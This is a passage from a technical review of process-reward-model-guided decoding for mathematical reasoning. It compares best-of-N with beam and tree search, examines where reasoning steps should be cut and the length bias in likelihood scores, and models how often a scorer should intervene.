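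If the PRM really is a value function, the only difficulty left is that nobody can list every possible next step, so the search has to decide when it has sampled enough of them. Cinquin and colleagues treat this as a stopping problem. Let m be the best score so far, f the unknown score of the next sample, and c the cost of drawing it. The search draws another sample as long as

E[max(0, f − m)] > c

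and estimates the distribution of f from the scores it has already seen. If m is 0.7 and the next score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so at a cost of 0.05 the search continues. Once it finds a step that scores 0.9, the expected gain is zero and it stops.

### Best-of-8 against tree search

Cinquin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model on 23 benchmarks, from elementary word problems to AIME 2025. The scorer was the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues built. Best-of-8 chose the solution with the highest score on its last step. The accuracies are averages over the benchmarks and are useful only for comparison with one another.

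| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy choice among 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy choice among 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 |
| Greedy choice, adaptive number of next steps | 71.4% | 143 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
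| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% | 82 |

No search method beat best-of-8. In paired tests across the benchmarks, the greedy methods were significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. Best-of-8 leads beam search by only 0.8 points on the overall average, which weights every benchmark equally. Two of the benchmarks, from China's university entrance exam, appear to have only 14 questions each, so one question in either set moves the average by 0.3 points.

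Cinquin and colleagues conclude that tree search uses more compute without performing better. This is true of most rows, but greedily choosing among six candidate steps generated about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. The study does not include a fair comparison, which would give best-of-N the same 56 million tokens, enough for five or six solutions per problem.

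The other greedy rows are better evidence against the PRM as a value function. If the PRM ranked next steps correctly, choosing from more candidates should help. With 20 candidates instead of 6, decoding used more than three times as many tokens, and accuracy fell slightly. The adaptive rule did not help either.

This could be because the base model rarely proposes a better step or because the PRM fails to recognize one. Cinquin and colleagues favour the second explanation because 79.8 per cent of problems had a correct solution among the eight samples, 7.1 points more than best-of-8 solved. However, part of this gap probably comes from guessing. The gap is widest, at 16 to 19 points, on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where eight attempts at a question with four or five options will often include the right letter by luck.

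The 46.0 per cent score for best-first search is weak evidence about the PRM. This method always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can return to an early line. A short prefix has fewer steps that could contain an error and may keep a higher score than a longer one, which would explain why the search reached an answer in only 52.7 per cent of cases. A version that favours longer prefixes finished slightly more often and scored 48.1 per cent.

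### Scores far from the end

To find out why search did not help, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the PRM's score at a step and the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They attribute the decline to poor credit assignment, meaning that the PRM has not learned which early steps lead to success.

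Some decline is unavoidable, though, even with perfect scores. If V is the exact chance of success and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the covariance of V and Y equals the variance of V, so their correlation is

corr(V, Y) = sd(V) / sd(Y)

where sd is the standard deviation. Suppose half of all solutions succeed, so that sd(Y) is 0.5. If half the prefixes at some early step have a 70 per cent chance of success and half have a 30 per cent chance, sd(V) is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.4. No scorer that sees only the prefix could do better, because the base model has not yet settled the outcome.

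The mix of problems also changes with distance from the end. The sampled solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a step ten from the end, and these probably belong to harder problems. Rollouts from the early prefixes would show how much of the decline is due to PRM error. The figure of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence of error, because almost nothing remains to be predicted there and an exact scorer would come close to 1.

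The PRM was trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, and on average its scores correlated less well with correctness on the other 21 benchmarks. This gap was present within about 30 steps of the end of a solution. At earlier steps, the correlations were low on all benchmarks. Results also varied widely between individual benchmarks. For last-step scores, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K. Outside the training data, it was 0.62 on AIME 2024 and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Best-of-8 used these last-step scores, so weak generalization also limits a method that scores only finished solutions.

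Cinquin and colleagues place their PRM between the terminal signal and the noisy signal. Its scores are somewhat informative for unfinished solutions but more reliable for finished ones.

### A tree search that uses only final scores

Monte Carlo tree search is consistent with this explanation because, in this study, it never used the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions. Each round of the search has four parts.

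1. Starting from the prompt, the search follows branches that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the branch, it adds newly sampled next steps.
3. The base model completes the solution from there.
4. The PRM scores the finished solution, and this score enters the running average of every prefix along the path.

This method judges a prefix by how its completions turn out, much as rollout labelling does, but it scores them with a PRM instead of checking them against a known answer. Its average rank across benchmarks was 3.26, the best among the tree searches and just behind best-of-8 at 3.13. An average rank of 1 would mean first place on every benchmark.

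The tree search's lower average accuracy is due to a single benchmark. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it scored 31.7 per cent against 74.0 for best-of-8. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 73.0 per cent for the tree search and 72.6 for best-of-8. But the tree search generated about eleven times as many tokens, enough for almost 90 complete solutions per problem. The result supports relying on final scores, but gives little reason to use them in a tree search.

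### Difficulty and budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, that the better method depends on the problem. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH questions, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Their PRM learned from rollouts, so its scores estimated a value. They compared beam search with a form of best-of-N that sums the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

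Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often did worse. Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

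Snell and colleagues suspect that the search exploited flaws in the PRM. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others had only one or two steps. A third method, lookahead search, wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, which should have made the scores more accurate. It generally did worst at a given budget, partly because the extra steps used up the budget. Best-of-N also exploited a PRM that they trained on the human labels of PRM800K, easily finding solutions with undeserved high scores.

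Someone who knew a question's difficulty in advance could pick the better method for it. Choosing a method for each of Snell and colleagues' five difficulty groups came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison leaves out the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a mathematical explanation of why wider search can backfire. In their model, one of n candidates is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and the scorer adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate. The highest wrong score rises with n, and it overtakes the expected score of the right candidate when n exceeds roughly

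1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 16 when Δ is 2.33σ. Dalal and colleagues expect search to reduce accuracy beyond this limit, but their assumptions do not imply that a random choice would be better. A random choice would find the right candidate only one time in n, and picking the highest-scoring candidate still does better than that. Selection does worse than chance only if the scorer's errors systematically favour bad candidates, as they apparently did with the repetitive and very short solutions that Snell and colleagues found.

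In their experiments, PRM-guided beam search scored between 3.4 and 8.9 points higher than generating a single solution on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not run best-of-N, so the result does not show whether scoring each step was worth the extra computation.

### Other models and another PRM

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 study. It used two other small base models, a different PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, four benchmarks, and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. In the 16 resulting comparisons, ordinary step-guided beam search beat best-of-N five times, lost nine times and tied twice.

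The budget had the opposite effect to the one Snell and colleagues found. Beam search won one of the eight comparisons at a budget of 16 and four of the eight at 64. All four wins came with the same base model, Phi-3.5-mini, and some of the differences amount to one or two questions. Still, the budget at which step guidance starts or stops helping evidently depends on the models.

Joo and Klabjan also changed the way the search selects prefixes. Similar prefixes tend to receive similar scoring errors, so a search that keeps four near-copies relies on one possibly inflated score. Their method, called maximin search, chooses the set of prefixes with the highest

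sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities)

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each prefix paired with itself, and B sets the strength of the penalty. Four identical prefixes have a similarity sum of 16 and a penalty of 4B, while four completely different ones have a sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B. The table gives the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, budget 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, budget 64 | Phi-3.5-mini, budget 16 | Phi-3.5-mini, budget 64 |
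|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2 | 76.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Step-guided beam search | 72.4 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Maximin search | 76.8 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 70.2 |

Maximin search had the best or joint-best result in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is a serious argument against scoring only finished solutions, because the PRM and the base models were the same in every row. The scores of unfinished solutions contained useful information that ordinary beam search did not use. The size of the benefit is less certain. Joo and Klabjan report average gains of 17 to 35 per cent over beam search, but these are relative gains and depend heavily on AIME, where a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent is an 88 per cent improvement but amounts to two or three questions out of 30.

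### Long chains of thought

All these base models write fairly short solutions. No one seems to have repeated Cinquin and colleagues' full comparison using models that reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and the nearest evidence is mixed.

On long traces, Wang and colleagues gained almost nothing from block search with this Qwen PRM, but more with their own value model. They no longer saw the same benefit from searching when they returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of taking a weighted vote. The comparison between early and late scoring may therefore depend partly on whether the final answer comes from one solution or many.

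Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search on eight open models, six of them trained for long reasoning. On AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, wider beams left accuracy flat or reduced it. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the search kept more than two partial answers. But the search ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities instead of using a PRM. Dalal and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their PRM with the model's own probabilities. Accuracy did not improve on one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points on the others. A text's probability is evidently a poor guide to whether its reasoning will succeed, but these results do not show that a trained scorer would fail on long chains.

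### The price of waiting

The most obvious objection to the 2025 study is that it tested one base model with one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the same outcome for other PRMs with similar weaknesses. Joo and Klabjan's mixed results with ordinary beam search fit that expectation, but their improved selection rule shows that such weaknesses need not determine the outcome.

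Best-of-N also completes every bad solution. If the second of ten steps contains a fatal error, the base model still writes the other eight. Suppose each new step has a 0.8 probability of being sound. A ten-step solution then has a 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7 per cent chance of being sound, and a set of eight has about a 60 per cent chance of containing at least one sound solution. Sampling eight candidates for each step takes roughly as many tokens as sampling eight full solutions. With a perfect step scorer, this search would almost always find a sound solution, because it fails only if all eight candidates for some step are bad. Current PRMs are far from perfect, so the experiments show little of this advantage.

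A search can also use more compute on some steps than on others. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* stops sampling once enough candidates score above a threshold and draws extra ones when none reaches a lower threshold. The paper's math experiments compare the method with majority voting and two other search methods, but not with best-of-N.

A search may also be able to steer a derivation without using a reward model to score unfinished work. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a beam search that prunes by token probabilities, which it estimates from sampled continuations, and applies the reward model only to complete responses. The paper finds that this method has a fundamental advantage over best-of-N, but the result is theoretical, and pruning by probability has performed poorly in experiments.

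Finally, best-of-N cannot help when none of the N solutions is correct. In the 2025 study, best-of-8 failed on 27.3 per cent of problems on average. No correct solution was available for 20.2 per cent of problems. For the remaining 7.1 per cent, the PRM did not select a correct solution that was available, and these are the only failures that a perfect check of finished solutions would fix.

Search can in principle solve some problems that none of the independent samples solve, and there is weak evidence that it did. Beam search solved nine of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while the eight independent samples included correct solutions to only seven. On AIME 2025, Monte Carlo tree search solved seven problems, and the samples included correct solutions to six. Both searches generated more tokens than the eight samples did, and a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck. The direction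 of the difference agrees with Snell and colleagues, who found that step guidance helped most on fairly hard questions, though not on the hardest fifth.

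## Where one step ends and the next begins

Any method that scores steps needs a segmentation rule to decide where one step ends and the next begins. The rule determines which pieces of text the scorer compares. A bad rule can split a claim across two steps or put a correct claim and a false one in the same step.

During decoding, a program has to recognise the end of a step as soon as the base model writes it, because generation must pause there while the scorer compares candidates. Finding the boundary is easier in training and analysis, where the cut can depend on later text. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026), a study of training, used a second model to write single replacement steps. No delimiter reliably stopped that model at the end of a step, so He and Li let it write up to 2,048 tokens and discarded everything after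 the first step. A guided decoder that samples many candidates per step would generate too much discarded text for this to be practical.

### Six rules

In the table, "other decoding" means methods that intervene while a model writes but use no reward model.

| Where a step ends | What the rule assumes | Studied for |
|---|---|---|
| New line or blank line | The layout follows the reasoning | Guided decoding, other decoding, training, analysis |
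| End of a sentence | One sentence makes one claim | Training |
| Marker requested in the prompt | The model keeps to the format | Training |
| Fixed number of tokens | A score need not wait for a complete claim | Guided decoding; a variant for training |
| Token of which the model is unsure | Decisions fall where the model hesitates | Guided decoding, other decoding |
| Change of role, such as from plan to calculation | A reader can tell the roles apart | Analysis; a fallback in training |

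Rules based on layout are the most common. *ConfSpec* (2026) speeds up decoding by having a small model draft each step and a larger one check it. It ends a step at every blank line, because models that write long reasoning separate their steps that way. The rule needs no extra computation and can be applied as the text is generated. However, *StepWiser* (2025) points out that a blank line often separates an explanation from its equation, so the rule splits one logical step into two. *StepWiser* instead fine-tunes the model to mark its own steps, each a complete part of the argument. This produces fewer, more meaningful steps, but the base model is no longer the original frozen one.

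Splitting text into steps at sentence boundaries works better for prose than for algebra. A displayed equation may have no full stop, the point in 3.5 does not end a sentence, and a long sentence can contain several claims. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports an attempt to reward individual steps during training, with steps split at sentences, new lines or explicit tags. None of the reward designs gave a useful signal at any of three model sizes. This is little evidence about the splitting methods, because the paper attributes the difficulty to designing a reward for each step.

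A prompt can also ask for headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". He and Li found that this did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 43.8 per cent on eight benchmarks with headings and 43.4 per cent without. Qwen3-1.7B used the headings in 99.6 per cent of 1,024 solutions, but Gemma-4-E2B-it, another small model, did so in only 75.4 per cent. When the numbered headings were missing, He and Li looked for repeated headings such as "Analysis" and "Conclusion", and if these were missing too, they treated the whole solution as one step. A decoder that used the same rule could not score such a solution until it was complete.

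Training can enforce the format. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no process reward to a solution with malformed markers. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for a pair of numbered tags around each step and intend each step to be self-contained. If the model is frozen, a decoder can only prompt for the format or discard candidates that don't follow it.

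Dividing a trace by the role of each passage is the hardest of these methods to apply while a model writes. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model to divide a finished reasoning trace into consecutive pieces, which must reassemble exactly into the original, and then sorts them into eight categories, which it uses only for analysis. Merging neighbouring pieces of the same category would give one step per plan, calculation or check. But a reader often can't tell that a check has ended until the next passage begins.

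### One quadratic, cut four ways

Suppose a base model's solution to x² − 4x − 12 = 0 includes a remark, a wrong guess and a correction. The first six rows of the next table give its whole answer. The fixed-length rule cuts the answer after every 15 tokens, counting each word, number, sign, bracket and punctuation mark as one token. For illustration, assume the model is unsure of "Factoring", the first "6" and "Wait". The last rule ends a piece at each of these tokens.

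| Rule | Piece | Claims completed in the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | Factoring looks easiest here. | none |
| | We need two numbers with product −12 and sum −4. They are 6 and −2. | one true, one false |
| | Wait, 6 − 2 = 4, so they must be −6 and 2. | true |
| | The equation becomes | none |
| | (x − 6)(x + 2) = 0, | true |
| | so x = 6 or x = −2. | true |
| Sentences | Factoring looks easiest here. | none |
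| | We need two numbers with product −12 and sum −4. | true |
| | They are 6 and −2. | false |
| | Wait, 6 − 2 = 4, so they must be −6 and 2. | true |
| | The equation becomes (x − 6)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 6 or x = −2. | two true |
| 15 tokens | Factoring looks easiest here. We need two numbers with product −12 and sum | none |
| | −4. They are 6 and −2. Wait, 6 − 2 | one true, one false |
| | = 4, so they must be −6 and 2. The equation becomes | true |
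| | (x − 6)(x + 2) = 0, so x | true |
| | = 6 or x = −2. | true |
| Unsure tokens | Factoring | none |
| | looks easiest here. We need two numbers with product −12 and sum −4. They are 6 | one true, one unfinished |
| | and −2. Wait | false |
| | , 6 − 2 = 4, so they must be −6 and 2. The equation becomes (x − 6)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 6 or x = −2. | all true |

For judging correctness, splitting by sentence works best here because it isolates the false claim. Splitting at blank lines puts a true statement and a false one in the same step, so they get a single verdict. It also makes "The equation becomes" a separate step, which contains nothing to judge.

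The cuts at tokens where the model is unsure look worst by this standard, but one of them falls exactly where the mistake begins. A value scorer could compare "They are 6" with "They are −6" and give the second a higher score before the model has written the false claim. The best place to cut therefore depends on what the score measures.

### Length bias

Some scores are biased by step length, even when every step ends in a sensible place. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) replaces the PRM with an ordinary large language model, used only to compute the probability of text written by a smaller model. The total log-probability of a step falls with every token, so it favours short steps. The usual correction divides the total by the number of tokens.

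Chegini and Feizi tested whether this correction is enough. They collected solutions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had written to problems from GSM8K, MATH and Minerva Math, cut them into natural steps, and had Qwen2.5-32B score each step given the ones before it. On all three benchmarks, longer steps still had higher average probabilities.

They do not explain the pattern, but one plausible cause is that the opening of a step is hard to predict and the rest is easy to predict from it. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −2 and each later token −0.1. A step of 5 tokens then averages −0.48 and a step of 20 tokens averages −0.20, so the longer step scores higher even though its tokens are no better.

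The evidence for the bias covers only the first two steps of each solution, and it pools steps from different problems, whereas a decoder compares candidates that follow the same prefix. Chegini and Feizi also never guided decoding with likelihood scores for natural steps, so the harm to accuracy is an inference. They acknowledge that a better-calibrated score for steps of varying length might work as well as making the steps equal in length.

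Their own method, blockwise guidance, avoids the problem by having the large model score chunks of equal length from the small one. Only a chunk that ends the answer can be shorter. In one version, the score is the large model's average log-probability for the chunk. The other subtracts the small model's average from that score, which favours chunks to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one does.

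The comparison is with step search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM. Chegini and Feizi chose the chunk length for each benchmark so that both methods ran their scorers about equally often, for example 9.1 times per GSM8K solution with chunks and 8.0 with steps. All methods in the table use 32 candidates. The Qwen columns pair Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 32-billion-parameter scorer, and the Llama columns pair Llama-3.2-1B with a 70-billion-parameter one. The figures are percentages of problems solved and are useful only for comparison with one another.

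| Method | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen | Minerva, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | MATH, Llama | Minerva, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| Best-of-32 by average likelihood | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 11.4 |
| Natural steps, PRM | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 77.3 | 46.8 | 12.5 |
| Fixed chunks, large-model likelihood | 90.4 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 81.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
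| Fixed chunks, difference in likelihood | 92.5 | 69.6 | 39.0 | 83.9 | 46.2 | 21.7 |

With the Qwen pair, fixed chunks scored by the difference score matched the PRM on GSM8K and MATH and clearly beat it on Minerva Math. With the Llama pair, they beat it on two of the three benchmarks. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a 72-billion-parameter scorer, the PRM did better, averaging 65.2 per cent over five benchmarks against 63.7 per cent for chunks.

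These results show that guidance can work with cuts that ignore the derivation's content, but not that fixed cuts are better than natural ones, because the scorer changed along with the cut. In the Llama pair, the likelihood scorer also came from the same family as the base model, while the PRM was a Qwen model. Running the PRM on fixed chunks and the likelihood scorer on natural steps would separate the effects of the two changes.

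Best-of-32 also used the large model's likelihood, but only on finished solutions, and on MATH it did worse than a majority vote in both pairs. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to timing, since the scoring happens only after the small model has made its mistakes. Length bias could be part of the reason, because finished solutions also differ in length.

Guidance by natural steps may bias solutions towards greater length. With 8 candidates, PRM-guided solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 311 tokens before the answer, compared with 173 with chunks and 159 without guidance. Chegini and Feizi suggest that the chunk method inherits the large model's concise style. The PRM might also give higher scores to long or extra steps, but their experiments do not test this.

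### AdaptiveStep

In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut a solution wherever the base model gave a low probability to the token it wrote. They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem and set the threshold so that 2 per cent of all tokens fell below it. They chose this figure by loose analogy with the share of human thinking that is slow and deliberate. They gave each piece a hard label from eight rollouts, so the resulting PRM estimates whether a step is likely to lead to a correct answer more than whether the step itself is correct.

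Dividing a solution at low-confidence tokens produces very different steps from dividing it at line breaks. In the mathematical solutions, only 2.7 per cent of the low-confidence tokens were new lines, while 21 per cent were inside mathematical expressions and 29 per cent were conjunctions. In programs, 80 per cent of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, which made up 19 per cent of all tokens, and most of those comments were plans for the lines that followed.

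The method decodes greedily until the probability of the most likely token drops below the threshold. The PRM then scores the prefix with each of the leading candidates attached, and the method adds the highest-scoring candidate to the prefix. The "step" therefore determines when the PRM chooses between single tokens. This makes the experiment a rare direct test of token-level guidance with PRMs on mathematics. The base models in the table are versions of Mistral and Llama fine-tuned on mathematical solutions.

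| Scorer | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama | MATH-500, Mistral | MATH-500, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 77.1 | 81.8 | 25.0 | 38.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 75.7 | 81.7 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| ER-PRM | 75.1 | 81.6 | 27.8 | 38.6 |
| AdaptiveStep, built on Mistral | 77.3 | 82.6 | 26.8 | 41.2 |
| AdaptiveStep, built on Llama | 79.5 | 83.5 | 28.6 | 42.0 |

Both AdaptiveStep scorers raised accuracy in every column. Liu, Lu and colleagues emphasise relative gains of 3.15 and 14.4 per cent, which amount to 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, which normally score at line breaks, slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K but mostly raised it on MATH-500, so scoring in an unfamiliar place apparently doesn't always reduce accuracy.

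An AdaptiveStep scorer raised the share of coding problems solved from 26.3 to 28.0 per cent on a set of LeetCode exercises and from 19.2 to 19.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The LeetCode set had 175 problems, so the gain there was three more problems solved.

These gains are hard to attribute to the cuts, because the scorers also differ in their training data and starting models. The two AdaptiveStep scorers were trained on the same mathematical solutions, yet their results differ by up to 2.2 points. The exact scoring positions made little difference when Liu, Lu and colleagues used these two scorers to choose among 64 finished solutions, judging each solution by its lowest score. The Llama-based scorer reached 90.5 per cent when it scored at the low-confidence tokens and 90.2 at five random positions, while the Mistral-based one reached 85.8 and 87.0.

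A rule based on confidence also misses confident mistakes. If the base model gives nearly all its probability to −4 as the sum of 6 and −2, the decoder doesn't call the scorer. It does call the scorer when the model's probability is merely split between interchangeable words. *Believe Your Model* (2026), a method that checks a model's confidence during generation, tried cutting at uncertain tokens, but the steps were so short that it had to add a minimum step length of 200 tokens. For reasoning tasks, the paper favors cutting at blank lines.

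### Credit for tokens and credit for steps

He and Li give a theoretical reason to treat whole steps as units. Their argument concerns training, where a method has to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. The credit for a piece of text is the change it makes in the value:

credit = V(after the piece) − V(before the piece)

Suppose writing "−6" in the quadratic raises the chance of a correct ending from 0.5 to 0.9. If "−6" is one token, that token gets 0.4 credit. If the sign and the digit are separate tokens, they might get 0.35 and 0.05. The total is still 0.4 because the value after the sign, 0.85, is added in the first credit and subtracted in the second. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, therefore affects how credit is divided within a step, but the step's total credit depends only on the values at its start and end.

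He and Li add a practical argument about rollouts. To tell whether a change of size Δ is positive or negative with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to run

N ≥ (2 / Δ²) · ln(2 / α)

rollouts from each side of the change. With α = 0.05, a step that changes the value by 0.1 needs about 740. If the effect is spread evenly over ten tokens, each changes the value by 0.01 and needs about 74,000. He and Li concede that the effect can also be concentrated in a few decisive tokens, such as a wrong sign, and then most of this advantage disappears.

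The effect of even a whole step can be too small to measure individually. He and Li ran 128 rollouts from the start and end of each of 30,000 steps written by Qwen3-1.7B. In successful solutions, a step raised the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points on average, but the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to 6.25 points. The averages are reliable, but the estimate for a single step often can't reliably show whether that step helped or hurt.

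The argument applies only partly to decoding. A decoder compares candidates after the same prefix, so it doesn't need to divide credit among the tokens already written. Under the conditioning rule, the ratios of successive values cancel just as the credits do, so with exact values it makes no difference whether "−6" is one token or two. It can make a difference in ARGS, because if "−6" takes two rounds, the reward model first scores a prefix that ends in a bare minus sign, and that score can decide the outcome. He and Li do not test decoding. Their argument also supports setting boundaries by content rather than by a fixed number of tokens, since a chunk of 20 tokens ends at a different word under a different tokeniser.

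### Doubts, restarts and checks

All of these rules work best on solutions that go straight from the question to the answer. Models trained for long reasoning also write guesses, objections, abandoned approaches and repeated checks. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an analysis of which steps influence an answer, splits such traces at blank lines and limits each trace to 100 steps to save computation. If a trace has more pieces than that, it merges neighbours evenly, so 140 pieces become 60 single steps and 40 pairs. Because the merging ignores content, a doubt may end up in the same step as the calculation it refers to.

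A more basic difficulty is that a false line may be a legitimate part of the reasoning. The model in the quadratic example withdraws its guess of 6 and −2 one paragraph later. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model label their training data, they told it to check one paragraph at a time and stop at the first error. A judge following those instructions would mark the quadratic solution incorrect without reading the correction. Labels from rollouts have the opposite weakness. The *Athena* trial showed that a model that repairs its own errors makes almost every step look correct. A proof by contradiction deliberately begins with a false assumption, so a judge has to know a line's purpose before deciding whether it is wrong.

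A step can be useful without bringing visible progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each piece of a trace raised the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. Only 4 per cent of the pieces raised it by more than 0.5, and long traces had a smaller share of such pieces. These findings alone do not show that most of a long trace is dispensable.

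Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against that conclusion in *CALM*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for a trial answer at the end of each step, on a separate branch so that the trace was unaffected. On olympiad problems, the model got 46.0 per cent of answers right when it was stopped once consecutive trial answers agreed, and 56.4 per cent when it finished its trace. The later doubts and checks therefore corrected some wrong answers. But when the researchers suppressed the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after the agreement, the model wrote about 20 per cent fewer tokens from then on and reached a similar accuracy. This intervention during decoding, which used no reward model, suggests that such words are a poor guide to which passages matter.

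*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) keeps the steps of a long trace and combines their scores with a score for the trace's overall strategy. Part of the step score measures agreement with the final response, so a decoder can't compute that part directly until the trace is complete.

The other response is to do without steps. Value-Guided Search does this and outperformed two PRMs on such traces. It also doesn't require judging whether a doubt is an error. However, a low score for a long block doesn't show which line is wrong, and the search may discard a sound first half along with a bad second half.

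The evidence leans towards not dividing text into natural steps when the goal is to choose among continuations by their chance of success. In Chegini and Feizi's experiments, fixed chunks performed about as well as natural steps, and the AdaptiveStep scorers worked about as well at random positions. Checking a proof still requires steps, because a verdict must apply to a definite claim. Steps are easier to identify in formal proofs, which consist of tactics with explicit boundaries.

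As a compromise, Li, Li and colleagues train with steps that run for a set number of tokens and then continue to the next line break. This rule keeps step lengths similar and most lines whole, and a decoder could apply it from left to right. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that changes only the rule for ending a step, with the same base model guided by the same scorer.

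## How often the score should intervene

Guidance granularity is the amount of text the base model writes between uses of the prefix scorer. It ranges from a single token in ARGS to a whole solution in best-of-N, with step search and blockwise guidance in between. A decoder that divides text by a fixed rule can use the scorer at every division, at every third one, or only at the end.

### Choosing between two noisy scores

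Suppose two candidates differ in value by Δ, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value. The error in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The better candidate gets the higher score with probability Φ(Δ / 0.141), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Difference in value, Δ | Chance of choosing the better candidate | Average gain over a random choice, in percentage points |
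|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 2.6 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 8.4 |

A difference of 0.2 is 20 times as large as a difference of 0.01, but it yields an average gain about 300 times as large, because the scorer is right more often and each right choice matters more.

Longer stretches of text tend to produce larger differences in value. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so it has no tendency to rise or fall as the base model writes. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If a typical token changes the value by 0.01, ten tokens change it by about 0.03 and a hundred tokens by about 0.1. Individual changes can be far from these averages, since one sign error can halve the value and a page of routine algebraic expansion may not change it.

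The same assumptions show how much a search loses by waiting. Let the base model write two continuations of M tokens at a time, and keep the one with the higher score, until it has added n tokens. If s is the standard deviation of the change per token and σ that of the scorer's error, the expected total gain in value is

gain = n · s² / √(π · (M · s² + σ²))

With n = 100, s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, choosing at every token gains 5.6 percentage points and requires 200 scores. Choosing every ten tokens gains 5.4 points with 20 scores, and choosing once after all 100 tokens gains 4.0 points with two. Waiting reduces the gain because the search cannot join a good opening from one candidate to a good ending from another. But when differences are small compared with the scorer's error, waiting loses very little and saves most of the scoring.

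*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where checking less often requires far more attempts. A monkey types at random, and a perfect checker compares its text with a target every g characters. With 26 letters, the monkey needs 26 attempts on average to get one letter right, but 17,576 to get three right together. A 12-letter target therefore takes about 312 one-letter attempts or about 70,000 three-letter attempts. The example favours frequent checks because the checker never errs and nearly every attempt is wrong. Those conditions are nearly reversed for a good base model with an unreliable scorer.

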